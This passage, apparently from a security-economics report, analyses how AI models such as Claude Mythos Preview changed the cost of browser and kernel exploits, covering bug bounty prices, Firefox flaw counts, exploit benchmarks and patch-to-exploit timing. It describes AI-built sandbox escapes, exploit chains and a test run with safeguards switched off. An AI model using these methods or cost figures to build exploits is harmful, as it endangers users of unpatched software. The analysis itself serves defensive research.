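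Google explained the new categories more clearly than the higher base. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google wanted to encourage research beyond critical memory flaws. Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for people who build new automated testing tools, to reward specialised work. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the focus as complex memory-safety flaws. These reasons don't explain why a basic report is worth four times as much as in April. Google also applied the new prices to reports it had received since 30 April and not yet evaluated, which suggests it thought the old prices were too low for work already done.

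Google may have raised its payments in October because the April cut drove away some people whose reports it still wanted. It would have had little reason to pay more if enough useful reports had kept arriving at $500. If so, the increase is weak evidence that a useful report costs a skilled person more than $500 to produce, including what they could have earned from other work in that time. It isn't evidence about computing costs, which may be far lower.

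### Apple and the exploit brokers

Apple offers higher rewards, which also increase as a chain gets through more layers. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million, for chains comparable to those in commercial spyware, and bonuses could take the total above $5 million. A chain that took over web content in Apple's browser engine and escaped its sandbox could earn up to $300,000. If the chain went on to let the attacker run any code with any permissions, the reward rose to $1 million, so Apple was offering more for the later layers than for the browser and its sandbox combined.

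Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish their prices. In September 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a full chain against Android that needs no action by the victim, and up to $2 million for one against the iPhone. Google soon announced a $1 million reward for taking over a Pixel, with up to $1.5 million for an attack on a preview version of Android. Security Affairs' *Google will pay up to $1.5m for full chain RCE for Android* calls this a response to the brokers. In April 2024 a rival broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. That month, Google paid at most $55,000 for a full Chrome chain.

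A broker's price list is an advertisement meant to attract as many sellers as possible, and the largest figures do that even if few exploits qualify for them. Completed sales are rarely public, so nobody outside the trade can tell whether Crowdfense paid $3 million for a Chrome exploit, paid a tenth of that or bought none.

Google concedes that brokers may pay more. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* warns that their money has "strings attached", because the seller must stay silent and accept that someone may use the exploit against dissidents or activists. Researchers have to choose between Google and a broker, because Google does not reward flaws that they have also disclosed to a broker.

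Google buys a flaw to fix it, whereas a broker's customer buys an exploit to use it, which is possible only until somebody fixes one of its flaws. If AI helps software makers find and fix flaws sooner, exploits will stop working sooner and a broker's customer should pay less for them. But more fixes also make working exploits scarcer, which pushes the price up. Because these effects oppose each other, a change in a broker's listed prices would be hard to interpret even if the list were accurate.

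### Why chains kept their price

Google cut its prices for parts of a chain far more than its price for a full chain. The simplest explanation is that full chains remained scarce. Google said they were getting harder, which supports this. It also ended a bonus for finished renderer exploits once it considered them almost routine, and it could have cut the full-chain reward in the same way if many chains had been arriving. It still had not announced a cut to that reward in October, although Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reported that month that the security company XBOW had earned the full amount. Google also raised its maximum rewards for single flaws in October, with the largest increases for difficult work, which fits scarcity too.

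Escapes can stay scarce and expensive to buy even after they become easier to develop. If a new method makes exploit chains cheap to build for only a few people, posted prices will be slow to reflect the lower costs of the most capable attackers, whom defenders have most reason to worry about.

The flood of reports could produce the same pattern of prices even if the cost of an exploit had not changed. A low base reward discourages people from submitting whatever an AI system suggests. A full chain needs no such deterrent because Google can check whether it works. Google also pays only for the first usable report of a flaw it did not know about. Its engineers now use AI to find and fix flaws themselves, as Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes, so outsiders are more likely to report a flaw too late to be paid.

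Chrome's release notes show how crowded the search for flaws had become. The August 2024 release contained 38 security fixes. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from 20 October, lists 353. It lists no reward for the six critical flaws at the top. Google reported one of them, an OpenAI tool reported another, and a single researcher reported the other four. One entry identifies that researcher as an Anthropic employee working with Claude. A high-severity flaw further down earned $10,000.

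The flood of reports alone does not explain well what happened in October, because Google raised its rewards for Chrome while reports were still overwhelming its open-source programme. Google must have had a good enough filter other than price, and it did keep its demand for evidence. According to Antipov, for example, a medium-severity flaw that did not involve memory earned $2,000 only if the report contained a specific fix or directly helped Google to develop one. Google could therefore raise the base reward without paying for flaws that did not exist.

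Budget limits are a weaker explanation for the cut in Chrome rewards. A programme with a fixed budget that receives ten times as many valid reports has to cut its average payment to a tenth, whatever a flaw costs to find. But Google expected its total spending to rise, and it raised its Android rewards on the same day. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that, after the October increase, Google offered another $250,000 for research that gains full administrative control in its cloud. The scarcer resource was probably the time of the engineers who have to check and fix what outsiders report.

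The value of the target explains much of the difference in price between products. At Google's invitation-only hacking events in 2025, the average payment per report was about $12,300 at the cloud event and between roughly $4,900 and $5,700 at the other three. Apple may pay more than Google because an iPhone holds more of its owner's secrets than a browser does. But target value can't explain why the price of the same Chrome flaw fell sharply in April and quadrupled in October, since Chrome was worth no less to its users in the summer.

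How much an outside report added to the work of Google's own engineers and tools did change. A basic report was worth little once Google could find the same flaw itself, though after trying $500, Google evidently decided it was worth somewhat more. A full chain still showed Google something its tools had missed and proved that the flaws worked together. This explanation fits both revisions better than layer costs alone, but it also means that Google's price for a flaw can fall because Google has become better at finding it, even if attackers have not.

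These prices therefore give good evidence of falling costs only for the renderer, and that evidence comes more from Google's explanation than from the amount. The payment for partial progress on the escape fell from $90,000 to $20,000, which could reflect cheaper discovery or less demand. The $250,000 payment for a full chain, like a contest prize, gives only a rough upper limit on the cost of building one.

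## Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview

Google's prices depend partly on what its own engineers can already find, so they measure the supply of flaws only indirectly. Mozilla's Firefox records measure it more directly. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April 2026, up from 17 to 31 a month throughout 2025, and published where they came from. Anthropic's models found most of the 423. Anthropic also tested how often those models could turn a Firefox flaw into an exploit, but it left out the browser's process sandbox, so the results apply only to the first layer.

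### From 22 flaws to 271

By late 2025, an Anthropic model could solve nearly all of a benchmark of known flaws, so the company's researchers wanted a harder test. They chose Firefox because it is complex and many people had already searched it thoroughly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model, could reproduce many old Firefox flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find new ones. It reported the first after twenty minutes, and while the researchers were checking and reporting that flaw, it found fifty more ways to crash the browser.

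In two weeks the model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, but only 22 were security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of these high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148.

Mozilla then built its own search system. Its earlier experiments, with models such as GPT-4, had produced too many false positives to be practical. The new system made the model demonstrate each suspected flaw with a test, and ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on one file. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and later moved to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that there were fewer than 15 false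 positives in total. Invalid AI reports were overwhelming bug bounty programmes in the same year, so careful checking seems to be the reason Mozilla had so few. Checking is easiest for memory errors, because a standard tool either detects the error or doesn't. Carlini and colleagues had no equally reliable check for errors in a program's logic.

Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla fixed another 152 flaws that month, of which outsiders had reported 41 and Mozilla had found 111 itself. Those 111 came in roughly equal parts from three sources.

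| How the flaw came to light | Flaws fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Older methods, such as automated testing with random inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about four in five of the flaws. The remaining 78 or so would still have been more than double the total for Mozilla's busiest month of 2025. Some of the outsiders were presumably using AI too. Mozilla's chart of monthly fixes, as transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison, shows 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

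### Severity ratings and working exploits

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated first, and a low-severity flaw is mostly a nuisance.

These ratings do not show that a flaw can be exploited. Mozilla's engineers look at how the browser crashes, assume that an attacker could exploit the dangerous kinds of crash with enough effort, and fix the underlying flaws. This policy is sensible for a defender because building exploits would take time away from repairs, but it does not establish how many of the 180 flaws an attacker could have exploited. In most cases, even a working exploit would have given the attacker control only inside a sandboxed process.

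Anthropic tested the step from flaw to exploit on Firefox's JavaScript engine. It gave Opus 4.6 flaws the model had found and asked for an exploit that could read and write a file on the target machine. It ran the test several hundred times from different starting points, and two attempts worked. The test cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per working exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. They thought this gave defenders an advantage, but one that was unlikely to last very long.

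About a month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts. If the second test had cost ten times as much as the first (a hypothetical figure), each exploit would still have cost about $220, a ninth of the earlier cost.

The 181 successes must include repeats, since Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports. They also involved only one layer, because Anthropic's test program imitated the Firefox process that runs a page's code but left out the process sandbox and several of the browser's other defences. Ben Asher and colleagues thought that the complete browser would have contained the two exploits by Opus 4.6, and the same caution applies to the 181 successes.

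Even Mythos Preview did not turn most flaws into exploits. In another test, Anthropic's models tried to cause the worst crash they could from about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five grades and took full control of the program in ten cases. Opus 4.6 caused somewhat under half as many mild crashes and never took full control. The ability to exploit flaws therefore seems to have improved much faster between these two models than the ability to find them.

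### Which layers gave way

The best-supported claim is that the renderer has become easy to break. The 181 exploits targeted this layer, and in the same month Google described such finds in Chrome as "almost routine".

Firefox's sandbox also had more flaws than Mozilla had known about. Mozilla published 12 of its bug reports, several of which describe sandbox escapes. In these tests the model started from a simulated takeover of the process that runs a page's code, so a real attacker would first have needed another exploit to take over that process. One escape also depended on another, hypothetical flaw. Older automated tests rarely find sandbox escapes, and Mozilla considered AI much more thorough at finding them.

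Mozilla's logs also show where the model failed. In recent years, outside researchers had found several ways out of the sandbox that used the same basic approach. Mozilla changed the browser's design so that the approach no longer worked, rather than fixing each escape separately. Mythos Preview tried the approach many times and, according to Help Net Security, failed every time. This is good evidence for removing a whole category of attack, since Mozilla did not have to find every flaw that the approach could have used. Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted in the same article, saw the result as support for layered defences, but it is narrower than that because the model found other ways out.

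Anthropic went further and produced complete browser chains. Carlini and colleagues report exploits for flaws in every major browser. One exploit combined four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Another gave an attacker direct write access to the operating system's kernel through a web page. The model developed the first stage of that chain on its own, then worked with Anthropic's researchers to add a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit. Carlini and colleagues do not name the browsers, because no maker had yet fixed the flaws. Their results show that Mythos Preview could help people get through every layer of a browser, but they do not give the cost or time for either chain.

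On Linux, Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. In a separate test, Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. These Linux kernel results are consistent with those from Pwn2Own, where five teams broke the Windows kernel in five attempts.

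All of these attacks began inside the machine, and the several thousand scans of the Linux kernel led to no working attack over a network. Mythos Preview did build one for FreeBSD, another operating system. Within several hours and without human help, it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave anybody on the internet full control of certain servers. The flaw was in code where the usual protections did not apply. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems differ in many other ways, but the model found remotely reachable flaws in both and succeeded only where those protections were missing. This supports the view that hard barriers still matter.

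### What the searches cost

Anthropic published search costs for two projects, neither of them a browser. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, so each finding cost a few hundred dollars on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost roughly $10,000 and uncovered several important flaws.

These sums paid for finding flaws, which were often not very useful to an attacker. The worst of the OpenBSD flaws only let an attacker crash the machine. Carlini and colleagues thought that a 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw, the one they describe in most detail, would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In the additive model, the search is only the first part of a layer's cost.

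The saving in skilled labour may matter more than the saving in money. An attacker who wants a chain of exploits ordinarily has to hire people with several rare specialities or buy the chain from someone who has. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Security testers told Anthropic that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

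Defenders still needed a lot of human labour. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes, and Anthropic paid professional contractors to check reports before sending them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. If these checks become unnecessary, defenders will save time that attackers never had to spend, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

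### Mozilla's argument that flaws will run out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published when Firefox 150 was released, argued that defenders could now win outright. Until then, browser makers had accepted that they could not eliminate exploits, and had tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste them.

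Mozilla argues that automated tools missed flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for one such flaw, while the defender had to find them all with too few experts. Mozilla says Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that people can. If so, the defender can use it to search the whole browser for flaws that only experts used to find.

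Mozilla also argued that those flaws do not hide worse ones. It had not seen the model find a flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Engineers design Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about whether it works correctly, and Mozilla doubts that future models will discover kinds of flaws that people cannot understand. It concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

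The first objection concerns new code. A finite number of flaws won't run out if programmers keep adding to it. Suppose they add *a* flaws a month, and each month defenders find and fix a fraction *f* of those in the code. The number settles where additions equal repairs:

*flaws present at each search = a ÷ f*

If 20 new flaws appear each month (an invented figure) and each monthly search finds a tenth of the total, the number of flaws settles at 200. If each search finds half, it settles at 40. Even a perfect search would leave each month's new flaws open until the next search. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that if AI does more of the programming, code could become too complex for people to understand, and its flaws could grow more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves. That would keep *f* in the formula from rising.

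Google reached a similar conclusion about Chrome, writing in July 2026 that bulk scans of the whole browser could not keep up with changes to its code. Google therefore also scans each change before or soon after it enters the browser, which stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May. This reduces *a* in the formula. These scans can't catch everything, because a change in one part of the browser can make previously harmless code elsewhere dangerous, although Google is trying to detect those cases too. Mozilla has also begun checking new changes.

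Chrome's counts do not yet suggest that its flaws are running out. Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The next release, in late July, had 370 security fixes and brought the year's total to over 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Google (2026) listed 327 for Chrome 152 in August, and one release in October had 353. Google was moving to more frequent releases, so similar numbers per release could mean more fixes per month. But a large backlog and improving tools would keep the counts high for a while even if Mozilla is right.

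Firefox's monthly count of security fixes fell from its peak. In late October, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, according to Alexander Antipov's Russian article *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026) ("A Firefox patch now tells hackers how to break old versions"). If Holley used the same counting method as the earlier chart, the total is at least about 1,390, of which 560 came by the end of April. That leaves roughly 140 a month from May to October, a third of April's total but still more than six times the monthly average for 2025.

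Other recent counts are hard to compare. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* notes that the official list for Firefox 150 had only 41 entries because Mozilla grouped most of the flaws it found itself. Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each one. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) ("Firefox 159 fixes 167 security flaws discovered with OpenAI's AI") gives the count for a release in late October. That is about four times the number of entries listed in April, but those entries covered far more than 41 flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to list flaws they find themselves.

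Layered containment can work even if Mozilla's claim is too strong, because defenders could stop full chains by removing every usable flaw from just one layer. The sandbox is a better candidate than the JavaScript engine if it exposes less code to attackers. But Mozilla's July (2026) and August (2026) advisories still included Firefox sandbox escapes reported by outsiders, after months of AI searches that had targeted the sandbox from the beginning.

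### How often two searches find the same flaw

A defender's search hurts an attacker only if it finds the flaws the attacker would have used. The overlap between two independent searches also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist in total:

*total flaws ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both*

Suppose a defender finds 100 flaws, an attacker finds 50, and 25 are the same. The estimated total is 200, and the defender's fixes leave the attacker with 25. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 1,000, and the attacker still has 45. Two searches usually find the same easy flaws, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

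Before AI, the overlap between privately held vulnerabilities and those found by others seems to have been small. A 2017 RAND study estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the zero-days in a private collection each year. At that rate, an attacker could keep most exploits for years. That figure is an average over many products, though, and most of them got far less attention than a browser does now.

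Results from 2026 are mixed on whether separate searches find the same flaws. Before Pwn2Own, Mozilla's fix for one researcher's Firefox chain also eliminated other contestants' entries, so several people had independently relied on the same flaw. At the same contest, five teams attacked Windows 11 without duplicating one another's flaws. Copies of one AI model can find many of the same flaws. Anthropic gave each copy a different file because the copies might otherwise have found the same flaw hundreds of times. But Google searches Chrome repeatedly and with several models, because results vary from run to run and models have different strengths. Google now prefers outside reports that add to its own findings, which suggests that many earlier reports had duplicated them.

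A newer model can still find more vulnerabilities in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported these findings in November, about nine months after AI searches of Firefox began. Some of the 81 flaws may have been in recent code, but the rest must have escaped Mozilla's earlier searches. We can't use the figure to estimate how many flaws remain, because it excludes those Mozilla already knew about, but it suggests that one thorough search isn't enough. If attackers use the same models as defenders, both should find more of the same flaws, and the attackers' exploits should stop working sooner. Exploits last longer when an attacker has a better model, because defenders find fewer of the flaws they rely on.

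### Repairs, updates and access

Mozilla could fix a single urgent flaw quickly even before the AI searches began. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025) records a new release 11 hours after the second of two Firefox exploits at that year's Pwn2Own, compared with 21 hours the year before. Neither exploit had escaped the sandbox. The difficulty in 2026 was the number of flaws, each of which needed a correct fix that broke nothing else.

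Google used AI for much of this work. By March it had received more reports of Chrome flaws than in all of 2025. A person used to spend between five minutes and half an hour or more assessing each one. At that pace, 1,072 reports would take roughly 90 to 540 hours. Google has automated most of the assessment, which it estimates saves hundreds of hours a month. Its models also draft fixes for most flaws, and other models critique the drafts before a programmer reviews them. Google now takes one or two days to assess an urgent flaw, fix it, and test and release the fix. Users then still have to restart the browser.

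Firefox and Chrome have both shortened the patch gap with weekly security updates, and Google was testing two a week in July, but this may still be too slow. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used an AI model that anyone can download to attack six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per release. The attacks on the most recent releases also used a flaw that Mozilla had not yet fixed, even though it had been searching for flaws with stronger models for eight months. The same method failed against Chrome.

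Mozilla plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times, so that an attacker who studies the latest fixes would learn about a flaw in only one layer. Antipov says Mozilla had not announced a date and didn't want to delay repairs to fit the plan. The plan makes a chain harder to build only if a flaw in another layer is still hard to find, so its success depends on how well Mozilla has searched the remaining layers.

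Few software makers can repair flaws as fast as Mozilla and Google. Under 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been fixed by early April, but this figure exaggerates how slow other software makers are, because Anthropic was still checking many of the flaws before reporting them. Slow repairs elsewhere also affect browsers, because browsers use other projects' code. Chrome depends on more than 2,300 outside components and delivers about 1,700 of them to users in some form, so a flaw in a small project can become a flaw in Chrome.

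Access to the best models was also uneven. The Next Web reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April to 12 named partners and about 40 other organisations, and that unauthorised users gained access on the day of the announcement. Holley says early access let Mozilla find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Software makers without that access had to search with weaker models, and could not count on finding their flaws before an attacker with a stronger model did.

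## Benchmarks and chains built from flaws already fixed

An attacker who learns of a flaw from its published fix still has to build an exploit during the patch gap. Researchers have measured this step more closely than any other part of an attack, usually by giving AI models already fixed flaws and counting the working exploits. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first exploit from a set of 18 Firefox fixes. The median fix in that set had taken 19 days to reach a Firefox release.

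### Why researchers use old flaws

Using a flaw that has already been fixed makes a model's exploit easy to check, because the exploit should work on the old version of the program and fail on the fixed one. If it works on both, the model has found some other way in. Researchers can also give every model the same flaws, and testing with them creates no new danger for users who have updated.

The main drawback of testing models on fixed flaws is that their training data may include the answer, since people publish exploits for old flaws and developers train models on much of the public internet. Anthropic avoided this problem in its Windows tests by choosing flaws from January and February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model it tested.

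These tests also leave out the search for the flaw, though that matters less than it used to. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85% in 2026. By October, Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 suspected flaws in open-source projects, of which its staff had managed to review about 6,000. Few of the suspected flaws would help anyone escape a browser.

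Most of the tests also cover only one layer. A model that takes over a browser's JavaScript engine in such a test does not have to escape the process sandbox or make a second exploit work with the first. The tests also leave out choosing a victim, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

### ExploitBench and Chrome's inner sandbox

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes a test made from 41 fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the engine's source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, but no example that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of spending because the tested models' prices differed about tenfold.

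The benchmark grades each attempt on 16 capabilities in five tiers. The first tier is reaching the flawed code, and the second is triggering the flaw. The third is limited control inside V8's own sandbox, the fourth is access to memory outside it, and the fifth is control of the whole process. A program grades the attempts using random values that change every time, so a model gains nothing by guessing or falsely claiming success.

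The benchmark keeps V8's usual defences on, so it partly answers the question of how much harder the inner sandbox makes an attack, which V8's engineers had left open in 2024. The eight publicly available models reached the flawed code on nearly every flaw and often crashed the engine. In the main setting, only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got past the inner sandbox, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview got past it on more than half of the 41 flaws and ran code of its choice on 18. In May 2026, the inner sandbox was therefore still an effective barrier against publicly available models, but a much weaker one against the strongest model tested.

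*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds results from a second setting, in which the test software nudges models to use their remaining turns or to finish in time. Across both settings, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 flaws. The next-best model, which used special supporting software, did so on two. Lee and Brumley's paper, dated a week earlier, reports that GPT-5.5 did so on one.

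All of this happens inside the renderer, so the 21 successes are exploits for the first layer only, not full browser chains.

Google pays for the same task through v8CTF, a standing contest. It offers $10,000 to the first researcher who exploits each of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use, even if the flaw is already public. Since Google learns nothing about where the flaw is, it is paying only for the exploit. The reward is twice the flat $5,000 that Google offered from October for getting past the V8 sandbox.

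One of Mythos Preview's exploits also worked almost every time, although the published exploits for that flaw were unreliable. Lee and the person who wrote one of the published exploits had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. Reliability matters most in a chain, because every exploit has to work. Four exploits that each work 99% of the time all succeed in 96% of tries, compared with 41% in the earlier example, where each worked 80% of the time. An attacker who gets only one try at a monitored target would gain more from this reliability than from cheaper development.

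Public models' success also depended heavily on the kind of flaw they received. Several gained partial control from one common kind, but none did from another. The kind of flaw made little difference to Mythos Preview's success. A defender who ranked V8's flaws by how hard they were for public models to exploit would have had a misleading list within months.

OpenAI's later models scored higher. Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026) ("OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra records a perfect 100% on a benchmark for turning vulnerabilities into attack code") gives 100% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure could be a share of flaws or a share of capabilities, so we can't compare it with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41. A perfect score should mean code execution on every flaw under either measure. If so, in about four months V8's inner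 sandbox went from stopping nearly all models to stopping none of the best model's attempts on known flaws. OpenAI limited the released version of Astra to secure code review and fixing flaws, and that version declines to write demonstrations of them.

At least one public benchmark for escaping containers, which separate programs that share an operating system, is now saturated as well.

### ExploitGym and newer models

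ExploitGym covers far more software, with 898 fixed flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of open-source projects. Researchers at four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, assembled it with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it starts further along than in ExploitBench. It must run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret as proof.

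In the main setting, each model has two hours and testers turn off every defence they can. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks by exploiting the intended flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Including tasks where the model retrieved the secret through a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36. Almost a third of Mythos Preview's successes came from flaws that nobody had pointed out to it. The researchers were right to exclude these from a test of exploiting a given flaw, but an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

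The tasks are easier than real attacks because the defences are turned off, but the two-hour limit makes them harder. Lee and Brumley found that some models take about eight times as many turns as others in two hours, so the scores partly measure how fast a model runs. They also object that another AI model judges whether an exploit used the intended flaw. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, in which case even a perfect attacker would score well below 100%.

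Cheng and colleagues report ExploitGym scores only with the defences off, and they don't report the cost per run. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much a layer of defence adds to the cost of an escape.

OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, has the highest reported score, 48.5% in November, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber 登场，性能提高 51%* ("OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber debuts, with performance up 51%"). OpenAI at first offered it only to approved customers. Later that month a Chinese team released MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a security model it had trained from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A promotional article, 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026) ("The strongest hidden master among China's security models crosses the chasm from finding flaws to exploiting them"), reports 211 successes for it.

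| Model | Score reported | Share of ExploitGym tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 1.7% (15 of 898) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 17.5% (157 of 898) |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | November 2026 | 32.1% |
| MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview | November 2026 | 24.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 48.5% |

The test conditions may have differed, since 211 is 24.3% of about 868 tasks, not 898. But the MopMonk result is important even if the comparison is rough. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. A small team passed Mythos Preview's score after six months. The team also reported a nearly 60% improvement over the original DeepSeek model, which implies that the original had roughly 130 successes without special training for this work.

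### Exploits within hours of a fix

Benchmarks of this kind measure how many flaws a model can exploit, but defenders also need to know how soon it can exploit them. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured this for Firefox and Windows (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

Their Firefox test used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, which had reached users in February and March. For each fix, the model received the source code change, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating. It had no access to the internet, Mozilla's private bug reports or Mozilla's test for the flaw. As in Anthropic's April exploit test, the engine ran on its own, without the process sandbox or the rest of the browser.

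The researchers first asked for an input that crashed the old version but not the fixed one. Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the 18 flaws. The fastest took about 12 minutes, and 13 took 40 minutes or less. The researchers then gave the models these inputs and asked for exploits that could read a file the engine should block access to. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight flaws, and the slowest took roughly 12 hours. Each time is the fastest of three attempts. An attacker could match it by running several copies at once, but would have to pay for all of them. Every attempt had a budget of three million tokens, but the study doesn't give a dollar cost for the Firefox work.

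The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code. The model had to compare the old and new versions of the compiled program, using some reference files and Microsoft's short public advisory. It started as an ordinary user on a real Windows Server system and had to gain full control by exploiting one of 21 flaws in the kernel. The kernel's protections were on, but the model did not have to escape a browser sandbox first.

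| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash from a fix | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: crash from a fix | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: full control | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The two models performed similarly at causing crashes but very differently at every later step. Anthropic found the same pattern in its April tests on open-source projects. A defender who judges a model by the crashes it causes would underestimate how much a newer model adds.

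Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total and took less than six hours. The eight exploits that gave full control cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, so a working exploit cost about 16 times as much as a crash. By November, an exploit could cost no more even when the flaw had to be found first. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 newly found flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control. The computing cost was $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw for the search, the exploit and a proposed fix. The comparison is loose because Linux's source code is public and Windows's is not, but in both cases getting through the kernel layer cost in the low thousands of dollars for an attacker who already has an account on the machine.

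Software makers may also need to change their forecasts of which flaws attackers will exploit. Companies use these forecasts to decide which updates can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely, but Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those and gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Their figures support this more for crashes than for exploits, since the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 and the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Experts also prepared the test machines and selected the flaws. An attacker watching Mozilla's source code would first have to work out which of many changes fixed a security flaw, and might not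 know how severe it was.

These objections matter little to the defender, because an attacker needs only one good exploit per layer, and the first one for Firefox took less than an hour. Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, produced two Firefox exploits after Anthropic turned off its safeguards, so ordinary customers were held back partly by those safeguards. Safeguards are much weaker on a model that anybody can download, and researchers outside Anthropic have already used such a model to attack recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

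### Five attacks by an unreleased model

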